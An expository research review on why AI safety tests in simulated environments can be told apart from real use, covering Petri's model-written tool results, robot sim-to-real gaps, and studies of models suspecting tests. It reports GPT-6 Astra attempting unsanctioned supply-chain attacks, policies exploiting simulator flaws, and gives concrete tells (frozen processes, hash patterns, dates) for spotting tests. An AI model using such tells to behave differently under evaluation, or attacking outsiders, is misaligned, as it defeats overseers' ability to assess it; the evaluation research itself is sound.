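Developers already use video world models to test robot policies, and Wu and colleagues describe several. WorldGym runs a policy inside a generated video and has a vision-language model judge whether the robot succeeded. WorldEval works similarly, and both teams checked whether simulated success rates ranked policies in the same order as real trials. Ctrl-World generates several camera views and adds a memory, and GE-Sim 2.0 includes judges of progress and success. For driving, OmniDreams generates the camera images inside AlpaSim, a conventional simulator that handles the traffic and physics. Because the simulator keeps a state for a car behind the agent, that car can keep moving regardless of what the network draws.

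WorldCraft and World Observer were tested on how well their worlds behaved, not on how an agent behaved in them. WorldProbe put an agent in generated worlds, but only to steer the camera.

How much the two failures matter in a robot test depends on where the camera is mounted. If it is fixed above the table where the task takes place, little goes out of view except what the arm covers. If it is on the robot's wrist, most of the table goes out of view each time the arm reaches for something.

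If an agent looks away from a process and back, finding it frozen could be a strong sign of a test. In STEVO-Bench, the hidden process failed to advance in 97% of Genie 3's scored videos. Suppose the same happens in 2% of real cases, for instance because someone has turned off the tap. A frozen process would then be about 49 times as likely in the generated world as in the real one. An agent that had put the chance of a test at 1% should raise it to 33% after seeing one frozen process, and to 96% after a second, independent one.

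These benchmarks show that such a tell exists, but none involved asking an agent whether it had noticed. If a VLM can overlook a stopped object when asked about its motion, an agent built on a similar model may well overlook it while working on a task. The agent also needs some record of the earlier view to compare with the new one. The model in *SayDo* had only three turns of camera frames, so it could have recognised an unchanged water level after five turns only if it had described the earlier level in words.

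## Environments in which a language model writes each tool result

An agent that works with software sees mostly text, such as directory listings, log files, database rows and messages from colleagues. A language model can write this text when the agent asks for it, much as a video world model generates a kitchen when the camera turns towards it. Petri works this way by default. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so errors in the invented text can affect published safety results.

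### A Petri run, step by step

A run starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what the researcher wants to test. For example, the seed might describe a situation in which an office assistant could delete records to hide a mistake. The simulator model, called the auditor in Petri, invents the rest. It writes the target model's system message (its standing instructions), declares the tools the target can use, and sends a first message as the user, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*. In this example, the user might ask why last night's backup failed.

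Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* describes each Petri tool as a name, a description and a list of parameters, with no program behind it. For example, if the target model asks to list the backup folder, Petri passes the request to the simulator model, which might make up three file names with sizes and dates. The folder didn't exist before that reply. If the target model then opens the newest log, the simulator model might write one that ends with a disk-full error. From then on the disk counts as full, but only because the conversation contains that error.

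If *h* is the conversation so far and *q* the target model's request, each result *r* is in effect a random draw from

P(*r* | seed, simulator model's notes, *h*, *q*).

As with video world models, the state *s* doesn't appear in the formula. The simulator model can only approximate a real server's probabilities, using what it has learned from text about servers.

The exchange continues until the simulator model ends it or reaches a limit, which is 30 turns by default (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. It also scores the simulation, including how plausible the scenario looked, and Meridian Labs advises researchers to check these scores before trusting those for the target model's behaviour. Petri can also screen the simulator model's output for realism, but this filter is off by default.

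The simulator model can also roll the conversation back to an earlier message. This removes everything after that message from the target model's context but not from the simulator model's. The simulator model can use this to try several approaches from the same point or to fix mistakes. For example, if it has just reported 40 gigabytes of free space on the full disk, it can go back and write a better answer. However, if the user named a colleague in the discarded part, the simulator model might later mention that colleague as if the name were still in the target model's context.

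### Values that must be computed

Some tool results have only one correct value. A SHA-256 hash, for example, is normally written as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. A language model can easily write a string in this format, but to get the right one it would have to carry out a long calculation without a mistake.

The target model usually can't check such a value with a tool, because the simulator model also writes the result of the check. It can still notice that two invented hashes of the same file differ, or that the hash of an empty file isn't the well-known value it remembers from training. The string itself may also look wrong. In a real hash, each character matches the one before it with a probability of 1/16, so the share of hashes without any such repeat is

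(15/16)⁶³ ≈ 1.7%.

People who make up random digits tend to avoid using the same digit twice in a row. If a simulator model always did this too, every hash it wrote would be about 58 times as likely in a test as in real use. A builder can remove this sign by having a program compute the hash after the simulator model writes the file.

Security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, are also hard for a language model to fake because each contains a signature that only the holder of a secret key can compute. In a simulated hacking exercise that Järviniemi and colleagues describe, Anthropic's model Opus 5 considered whether a tool's report that a certificate was valid had been "synthesized". A language model had written that report and every other tool result in the exercise.

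### Public facts that the target model remembers

A target model can compare tool results with what it learned in training. In another of these exercises, Mythos 5 concluded that the GitHub it was using was fake, and it listed the statistics for Linux, one of the site's best-known projects, among the simulated items. A simulator model with similar training can avoid large errors about famous projects, but it also has to make their statistics change in the right direction over time. If the target model remembers a project with 50,000 followers, 52,000 a year later is plausible but 31,000 is not.

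The target model's training data ends before the model is used, so an accurate tool result can look wrong to it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether a software maintainer was real, about 12% of its answers cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, even though Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. A builder who sets the scenario in an earlier year to avoid this reaction has to keep every software version, certificate and news item consistent with that year. Obscure invented companies are easier to simulate than famous companies because the target model has nothing to compare them with.

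### Contradictions with earlier results

Suppose the target model corrects a customer's address and reads the record again ten turns later. A database would have stored the new address and would return it. The simulator model has to find the correction in the conversation and apply it to a record it wrote earlier. It also has to update everything that depends on the change, such as the date of the last edit or the number of customers in each town. Every new result adds to what later results must agree with, so the task gets harder as the run goes on.

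Connecting the simulator model to real code avoids much of this work, but the code can cause its own contradictions. Meridian Labs publishes an example Python program that runs the target model's queries on a real database. It passes on only the first 100 rows of any answer, with no notice to the target model that rows are missing. A target model that counted 250 customers and then listed them would see only 100. The program also closes the database without saving, so under Python's default settings, an address the target model had just corrected would revert to the old one. Both faults are easy to fix, but a builder who copied the example might attribute the resulting confusion to the target model.

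### How well language models keep track of state

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models predict what a tool call does. They collected 400 calls from 167 small software environments, such as a task list and an equipment store. For each call, a model received the environment's full state and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

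Let *s* be the state before the call, *o* the correct reply and *s*′ the correct state afterwards. If the model predicts the reply *ô* and the list of changes *C*, it receives two scores:

Feedback Match is 1 if *ô* = *o*, and 0 otherwise. Config Match is 1 if applying *C* to *s* gives exactly *s*′, and 0 otherwise.

A single wrong field is enough for a Config Match of 0. When a call changed nothing, the seven models tested almost always left the state alone. When it changed something, they got the new state entirely right in only 10% to 23% of cases. An expanded set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows how accuracy falls:

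| Changes to the state | Gemini 3.1 Pro: reply correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: state correct | All seven models: state correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 45% | 8% | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive calls. In the original set, the models did best on large changes that followed one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering helped little, with 19% to 25% of changed states correct in the original set. The researchers also trained a small model for this task. It beat the seven larger ones overall but got only 2% of states right when there were five changes.

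Some of the errors contradicted information the model had been given. When a call asked to mark a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that the task was "already completed", although the supplied state listed it as in progress. For the same call, Gemini wrote that another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote that the task could not be found. Another call submitted three wildlife sightings made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three other models rejected their latitudes, which were valid. Rules of this kind are common in real software, but this tool's code contained none of them.

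Other errors stay hidden at first. When someone returned a piece of equipment, the code updated four fields and added an entry to a log. Most models left out the log entry, and GPT-5.4, which included it, gave it the wrong identifier. The reply to the agent could still be correct. On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven models gave a perfectly correct reply at least half the times they got the resulting state wrong. An agent would not notice a missing log entry until it opened the log.

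These scores don't estimate how often an agent would see a contradiction in Petri. They are too strict in one respect, because they count wrong values that an agent couldn't detect. In a login check, for example, Qwen3.5 predicted a verification time of 08:25:00 when the code had recorded 08:24:25.92. That counted as a failure, but an agent wouldn't know the right time to the second. It might still find the round number odd, because a clock that records hundredths of a second shows an exact minute only once in 6,000 readings. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved values like this, which depend on when the code runs.

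In other respects, EnvSimBench is easier than simulating a whole run. It gives the model the current state and the code, and it scores each call separately, so an error on one call doesn't affect the next. Petri's simulator model has to work out the state from the conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. If it handled 95% of state-changing calls correctly and errors were independent, a run with 20 such calls would be error-free only 36% of the time. But an invented tool has no code for its results to contradict, so the simulator model can choose any plausible rule as long as it applies that rule consistently. Newer simulator models may also do better than the seven that Liu and colleagues tested.

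### Simulation errors in the GPT-6 Astra study

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report errors from a much longer and more demanding simulation. Their team at UK AISI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack outsiders without permission. Opus 5 was the main simulator model. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The team had found that simulation awareness was a problem in early versions of the test, and improved the simulation before these runs.

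The runs began in the middle of an exercise, with the target model receiving a summary of many hours of failed attempts. Agents write such summaries for themselves when a task becomes too long for their memory. None of this work had taken place, so the summary was a form of on-demand computation. It also described a lot of content that the simulator model would have to write if the target model looked for it. One summary mentions a results file with 2,143 rows and a log that has recorded a server's status every five minutes since the previous morning. If the target model opened that log, the simulator model would have to produce about 220 entries with the right times.

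The same summary names two of a computer's network ports and then refers to "all other 65535", although there are only 65,535 in total. This error is hardly evidence of a test environment, since a person or an agent taking notes in a real exercise could easily make it.

The team made four repairs to the simulation:

- It gave the simulator model simple tools for things it had been getting wrong, such as hashes.
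- It changed the simulator model's instructions so that it would more often notice when the target model had pointed out an error, and would then write the result again.
- It allowed more turns than usual, which left room to go back and correct mistakes.
- It warned the simulator model about mistakes that had been common in earlier runs.

The study doesn't measure these repairs separately. A program that computes hashes prevents the error whether or not the target model would have noticed it. Rewriting a result helps only after the target model has mentioned the problem, so errors it noticed but didn't mention remain. Going back to rewrite a result also removes the target model's remark from the version of the run that continues, so a count of how often the simulation fails should include the discarded branches. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also found that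 access to real code and past tool results can make invented results harder to tell from real ones.

Some errors survived the repairs. GPT-6 Astra read the code of a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, and found that it checked whether text was equal to a true-or-false value, which it never could be. The researchers confirmed the bug. A hash tool couldn't have prevented it, because the simulator model had written code that looked right but didn't work. Running the page in a real browser might have exposed the bug before the target model saw it. A bug in a real page that many people use every day would probably not last long, though real websites have bugs too.

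GPT-6 Astra also reported errors that didn't exist. It counted 63 characters in a hash that had the correct 64, and wrote "suspect synthetic". Language models process text in chunks that often contain several characters, so they are prone to miscounting characters.

Such a count is therefore weak evidence even when the simulator model does make mistakes. Suppose the target model miscounts 5% of correct hashes, and the simulator model gives 1% of its hashes the wrong length. If the target model catches 95% of those, about 5.9% of hashes will seem to have the wrong length in the simulation, compared with 5% in real use. The apparent error is only about 1.2 times as likely in a test. If a program computes the hashes instead, the apparent error is equally likely in a test and in real use, although the target model may still act on its mistaken conclusion. Builders should check each complaint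 by hand before they change the environment, as the UK AISI researchers did with these two.

### How often models state that results are fabricated

In November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues reported how often eight models wrote in their reasoning, during exercises of this kind, that their tool results were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and each of the other six in less than 10%. These rates include only confident statements, not runs in which a model merely raised the possibility.

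The statements were correct, because a language model had written all the tool results. But the rates don't show how well the models can tell simulated results from real ones. For that, researchers would also need to know how often GPT-6 Astra makes the same statement in real exercises.

Longer runs are also more likely to count, since one statement is enough. In runs that used the full budget, GPT-6 Astra typically took 146 turns. If it had a 1.5% chance of making such a statement on each turn, independently of the others, it would make at least one in 89% of those runs. With the same chance per turn, it would do so in only 36% of 30-turn runs. Real statements probably cluster around particular results, but rates from short and long tests are still not directly comparable.

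Researchers can also overlook or misread a model's statements about its environment. Souly and colleagues found that their automated tools, when given a whole transcript, sometimes missed places where GPT-6 Astra identified the environment as simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. They then had the tools assess each message and block of reasoning separately. Even when a statement is found, it can be ambiguous. A model that calls GitHub fake may mean that the organisers of the exercise have built a working copy of the site, or that no program is running and a language model is writing the replies. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't always tell which the model meant.

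A model's statement about whether a target is real may not reflect a settled judgement. Within a single run, GPT-6 Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. It sometimes cited the simulation as a reason for going ahead with an attack, but Souly and colleagues caution that this may have been a justification rather than the cause. A model can also suspect that its tool results are fabricated without writing so, in which case the rate of written statements underestimates how often it suspects this.

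## What robot simulators show about exploited flaws

A language model that calls its tool results fabricated has considered whether its environment is real, but a simpler agent can exploit a flaw in its environment without doing so. The clearest examples come from robotics, where researchers can run the same agent in a simulator and on a physical robot and compare the results.

### Where simulators and reality differ

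The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's behaviour or performance in simulation and in the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the gap in performance from the differences between the two environments that cause it. If *J*(*π*) is the average score of a policy *π*, the performance gap is

*G*(*π*) = |*J*_sim(*π*) − *J*_real(*π*)|.

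A simulator can be wrong about many things and still leave this gap small, provided the policy copes with the errors.

Many simulators model an ideal camera, without lens flare or the skew that a real sensor records when something moves quickly. Coarse levels of detail and missing reflections make the images less realistic still. Physical contact is harder to simulate than images. Real materials deform, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate during a single grasp, but simulators usually calculate forces at only a few points, with a simplified rule for friction. A mug that sits firmly in a simulated gripper may therefore slip out of a real one.

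Simulators also tend to add sensor noise of a constant size, although a real depth camera is noisier for distant objects and often loses data at object edges. Simulated motors often respond instantly, while real ones lag behind their commands, and messages to a real robot can arrive late or not at all. The scoring can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part wouldn't hold in a real fixture.

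### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examines a flaw in Habitat, a simulator used for a navigation competition that year. The agent receives a camera image and the coordinates of a goal. It can turn, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

When an agent in Habitat walked into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall. Many simulators and game engines allow this because it makes steering smoother for people. A real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Agents trained by trial and error learned to press against obstacles and slide around them, and the scoring rewarded this. The main score was success weighted by path length (SPL), the average over all runs of

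*S* × *ℓ* / max(*p*, *ℓ*),

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest possible path and *p* is the length of the agent's path. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall.

To find out whether the simulated scores predicted real ones, the team scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles and imported the scan into Habitat. They ran nine agents on the same routes in the scan and on a wheeled robot, 810 runs in all. Let *s*ᵢ be the score of agent *i* in simulation, *r*ᵢ its score in reality, and *s̄* and *r̄* the averages over the nine agents. The team's measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

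Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²].

The correlation is 1 if real scores rise exactly in line with simulated ones, and near 0 if simulated scores barely predict real ones. The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of motor noise. The best combination matched the competition's settings, except that agents could no longer slide.

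| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine agents. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation (0.18) and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The second is probably also too high, because the team used the same nine agents to choose the settings and to measure the correlation. The first is low partly because all but one agent succeeded in nearly every simulated run when they could slide, which left few differences to correlate.

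Kadian and colleagues' results are milder than their claim that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. On a large set of scanned buildings, the three agents trained with sliding fell from an average SPL of 0.61 to 0.34 when the team turned sliding off, while the six trained without it fell from 0.63 to 0.46. This suggests that the first three depended on the flaw. But in the real room, those three averaged 0.61 and the other six averaged 0.55. The other six had also trained with simulated motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

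Adding motor noise made the predictions worse, perhaps because the noise model didn't match the real robot. Removing 5% of the triangles from the scan lowered the correlation by 23%, so coarse geometry can distort a test even if no agent notices it.

### Exploiting a flaw without recognising it

An agent can learn to slide along walls without representing that it is in a simulator. Trial-and-error training makes actions more likely if they led to higher scores. The three agents trained with sliding had never encountered a wall that stopped them, so nothing in their training rewarded them for distinguishing simulated walls from real ones. Kadian and colleagues didn't examine what the agents represented internally, but the training explains the behaviour even if the agents didn't represent being in a simulator. Kadian and colleagues also mention an older case in which simulated evolution was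 meant to produce walking creatures but produced tall ones that fell over and somersaulted.

An exploit therefore doesn't show that the agent knows it is in a test, and an agent that says nothing about its surroundings may still be exploiting them. Test builders can check for exploitation more directly by removing the suspected flaw and seeing whether the agent's behaviour or score changes, as the team did with sliding.

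Another check, the offline replay error, can miss this kind of flaw. It replays a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and real states over *T* steps:

*E* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*s*ₜ(sim) − *s*ₜ(real)‖².

If the real robot never touched a wall during the recording, the replay could match it almost perfectly even if the simulator still let the robot slide along walls. Recordings used to check a simulator should include collisions, dropped objects and other events a careful operator would avoid.

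### Policies that do tell simulation from reality

A policy trained on both simulated and real examples can retain information about which kind it is receiving. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target position, using simulated examples from a planning program and real ones from a human operator. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to determine from a policy's internal activity whether its input was simulated or real. Probes near the input were right 100% of the time, as expected, since the images looked different. Probes at the policy's last layer were still right 74% to 93% of the time, although the policy could have discarded this information by then.

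A further experiment, which used a second simulator in place of reality, suggests why the policies kept distinguishing simulation from reality. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look identical lowered the success rate, and adding a label that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics was the same, doing so raised the success rate. The distinction therefore helped only when the two simulators required different actions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. Policies did best when they processed simulated and real scenes in similar ways but could still tell them apart.

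In the study by Wei and colleagues, the best policies moved more like the planning program in simulation and more like the human operator in reality. Testing such a policy only in the simulator would mostly measure how it behaves there, and it would behave differently in real use without having any concept of a test.

### How well simulated tests now predict real ones

Recent studies often report high correlations between simulated and real scores, though mostly for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. *EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani et al., 2025) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between real navigation scores and scores in scenes reconstructed from phone recordings. *RoboWorld*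 (2026) ran eight robot policies in a learned video world and closely reproduced their real ranking, with a correlation of 0.989 according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators, with less favourable results. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and checked whether each simulator's ranking of the policies matched the ranking from the real robot. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. With five policies, a correlation of 0.70 can mean that one policy is two places out and two others are one place out. Agreement also depended on what was changed. VLA-Arena's ranking matched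 the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting and image quality changed.

Briefly training the policies in REALM before the test raised its average from 0.70 to 0.875. This helps a developer choose between policies, but because it changes them, it doesn't suit a test of a finished model.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real rates doesn't mean that the simulated rates are right. Suppose three policies cause damage in 20%, 10% and 4% of real runs, but in only 10%, 5% and 2% of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1, although each simulated rate is half the real one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores of this kind, which rank policies well despite a systematic bias. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a video world built on Google's Veo that underestimated how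 often policies succeed. Researchers also used that world to search for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of what they found on the real robot, so a simulator can reveal a danger even if it gives the wrong frequency.

Running more simulations doesn't remove a bias. SureSim, also described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, combines many simulated runs with a few real ones to estimate real performance. When the simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, the combined estimate was no more precise than one from the real runs alone. A good correlation between simulated and real results can also weaken once developers start optimising for the simulated score. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make gains in one hard to carry over to the other.

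### Randomising the simulator

A common way to stop a policy from relying on one simulator's peculiarities is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training. The developer chooses a range for textures, lighting, friction, delays and so on. If *ξ* is one combination of these settings and *p* the distribution from which the software draws it, training looks for the policy with the highest average score over all combinations:

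maximise E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *p*.

If the robot slides along walls in half the runs and is stopped by them in the other half, pressing against them is no longer a reliable shortcut. But if the developer varies only the colour of the walls, the robot can still slide along them in every version, and the policy can still exploit this.

A policy with a memory might also learn to identify which version of the simulator it is in. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which part of the network learns to infer the physical properties of its surroundings so that the policy can adjust. A navigation policy of this kind could bump into a wall once and then slide only in the runs where sliding worked. It would recognise a setting of the simulator without needing to represent that the world was simulated.

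Randomising can even make a test environment easier to recognise. Suppose 70% of real homes have white walls. If every simulated home has white walls, a white wall is about 1.4 times as likely in a test as in real use, and five such homes give odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of a test. If the builder instead gives each simulated home one of ten colours, including white, with equal probability, a coloured wall is three times as likely in a test (90% against 30%), while a white wall is seven times as likely in real use. On average, five simulated homes would then give an agent that knew these frequencies odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of a test.

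Random colours help in training because a policy that copes with purple walls should also cope with white ones. In a test, the builder should make each feature as common as it is in real use. Some features would still be the same in every version, such as overly sharp shadows, and an agent could use them to recognise the whole set.

### Classifiers that separate simulated from real images

Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish simulated from real images, and then train the policy to defeat it. In this method, adversarial domain adaptation, the first part of the policy turns each image into a list of numbers *z*, and the classifier estimates the probability *C*(*z*) that the image is real. The classifier learns to reduce its error

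−E_real[ln *C*(*z*)] − E_sim[ln(1 − *C*(*z*))],

while the first part of the policy learns to increase it. If this works, *z* no longer reveals where the image came from.

Training a model to ignore the difference between simulated and real scenes can go too far. Lei and colleagues found that, among policies that had lost the distinction, those that processed the two kinds of scene more similarly tended to perform worse. The method also leaves the images unchanged, so another model may still recognise them as simulated. Someone testing a finished model can't retrain it in this way.

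Such a classifier is more useful to a test builder for measuring how much simulated images differ from real ones. If it correctly labels a share *a* of new images, half of them simulated, then the total variation distance *δ* between simulated and real images is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90% means that *δ* is at least 0.8. At 50% accuracy the lower bound is 0, but a better classifier might still reveal a difference.

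A builder can also train a network to make simulated images look real. *Tactile MNIST* (2025) did this for a sensor that identifies digits by touch, through a soft gel that deforms on contact. The converted images still differed from real ones, largely because the gel wore down while the researchers were recording the real data. A simulation can therefore become less accurate as the equipment ages.

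### Suspicion of a test in SayDo

Unlike the policies discussed so far, the models in *SayDo* can report what they represent about their surroundings, at least when their reasoning is visible. This benchmark from November 2026 gives six models eleven laboratory and household jobs, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one job, the operator asks the robot to light a candle, which stands just below a curtain. In the single-turn settings, the model gives one answer or plan. In the closed-loop settings, it acts step by step and sees the results through either a text log or camera images of a simulated arm in Nvidia's Isaac Sim. The 11,480 episodes include versions with no hazard and versions with a safe way to do the job.

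In the hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and without it the rates are 9% and 2.5%. DeepSeek suspected a test less often in the simulator than in most single-turn settings even though it wrote more there, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the drop.

The unrealistic images had no consistent effect on whether the models suspected a test. When an image replaced the written description of the scene, suspicion rose from 6% to 36% for Qwen3.8-27B but fell from 43% to 33% for DeepSeek. In the simulator, DeepSeek suspected a test in 29% of hazardous episodes and 14% of harmless ones. The hazardous and harmless versions had nearly the same images, so much of DeepSeek's suspicion probably came from the hazard.

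The simulator also had a flaw that models could have noticed. When the arm failed to put an object into a sink, a fridge or certain other places, the software sometimes placed the object there upright and reported success. This happened in 398 of 3,800 closed-loop episodes. The study doesn't report whether any model remarked on it.

DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. These figures combine all six settings. DeepSeek suspected a test most often in the first chat setting (61%), where it acted unsafely only 2% of the time. In the simulator, it suspected a test less than half as often and acted unsafely 80% of the time. The suspicious episodes would therefore look safer overall even if suspicion had no effect within any setting.

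The last two columns give a rough correction based on the published counts. They show what the overall rates would have been if suspicious and other episodes had been equally unsafe within each setting.

| Model | Suspicious: actual | Others: actual | Suspicious: expected | Others: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 28% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 29% | 37% |
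| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 56% | 63% |

The mix of settings accounts for almost two-thirds of DeepSeek's difference and all of Qwen's. The rest of DeepSeek's could come from the tasks, since an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* is therefore weak evidence that suspicion changes behaviour, though experiments that control a model's beliefs directly may show more clearly whether it does.

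### What missing and summarised reasoning hides

The three open-weight models in *SayDo* returned their full reasoning, but the others didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol returned reasoning in only 104 of its 640 hazardous episodes, and none of it suggested that the model suspected a test. Because it could have suspected one in any of the other episodes, its true rate of suspicion could be anywhere from 0% to 84%. GPT-6 Astra returned reasoning in 75 episodes and voiced suspicion in one. This is weak evidence that it couldn't recognize a test, because it often called its tool results fabricated in the UK AISI's hacking exercises.

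For Claude Fable 5.2, the study had only summaries of the model's reasoning. None of the 603 summaries from hazardous episodes mentioned a test, but 5 of the 551 from harmless episodes did. Summaries can therefore preserve such a remark, but nobody outside the developer can check how often they omit one. Software that condenses a long text to its main points can easily omit a passing "this might be a test".

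Hidden suspicion also affects the comparison between suspicious and unsuspicious episodes. If a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down, the episode counts as unsuspicious. If silent suspicion also makes a model behave better, the unsuspicious group would look safer than it is, and the comparison would understate the effect of suspicion. A second classifier can't correct this. In *SayDo*, classifiers from two model families gave the same label to at least 97% of episodes, but both read the same text and would miss the same unwritten thoughts.

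## Measuring and narrowing the difference between tests and real use

To measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, researchers can count the suspicions it writes down, as *SayDo* did. They also ask the model directly, look for signs in its internal activity, or show it a transcript from a test next to one from real use. These measures often disagree, so a builder who removes a shortcut may see an improvement on one and none on another.

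### Suspicion that the model writes down

To measure how often a model says it suspects a test, a judge (usually another language model) reads its reasoning and answers and marks every remark about being tested. The count misses suspicions the model doesn't write down, so it can hide a trend. In the UK AISI comparison that Donnelly and colleagues cite, spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% of interactions for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better at recognising tests. A test builder who saw only these percentages would conclude that the tests had become more convincing.

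The count also depends on how it treats discarded branches of a run. Suppose the target model calls the situation a test three times, and each time Petri's simulator model rolls the conversation back and tries again. On the fourth try, the target model does not call it a test. The run's suspicion rate is 0% on the last branch, 75% on average over the branches, and 100% if any branch counts. Souly and colleagues report all three measures for this reason.

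Judges also differ a great deal in how they rate suspicion. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for spoken suspicion on a ten-point scale and compared the ratings with those of several models. Opus 5 was asked about suspicion alone, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the person's. GPT-5.4 scored about forty qualities of each transcript at once. Its suspicion ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the person's and were 2.8 points lower on average. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

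Even an accurate count of how often a model says it is being tested needs a comparison with real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave two Claude models harmful requests that real people had typed into a chatbot. Both models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, at a rate of about 1%.

### Asking the model directly

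*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, set the pattern for asking models directly whether they are seeing a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally between tests and real use, and also between chats and agent tasks. Nine models and two people judged whether each transcript came from a test.

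The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On agent tasks, Gemini scored 0.95 and people scored 0.996. On chats, which were harder, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81. Agent transcripts usually contain more evidence, such as the synthetic web pages that some models mentioned in their explanations. The stronger models also named particular benchmarks, so part of their success came from remembering published tests. All these models are now several generations old.

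Asking a model whether it is being tested raises the possibility of a test, however the question is worded, and some of the models in the study treated the question as a clue. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, a correct answer also doesn't show that the model was considering this while it worked. Only what it thought then could have changed its behaviour.

The answers are poorly calibrated as well. The models in the 2025 study answered "test" too often. Kissane and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it sometimes rated genuine coding sessions near 0. Its ratings clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements in a test environment's realism hard to detect.

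### Signs in the model's activations

A model might represent that it is being tested even if it doesn't write this and nobody asks. Researchers look for this by training probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a prompt.

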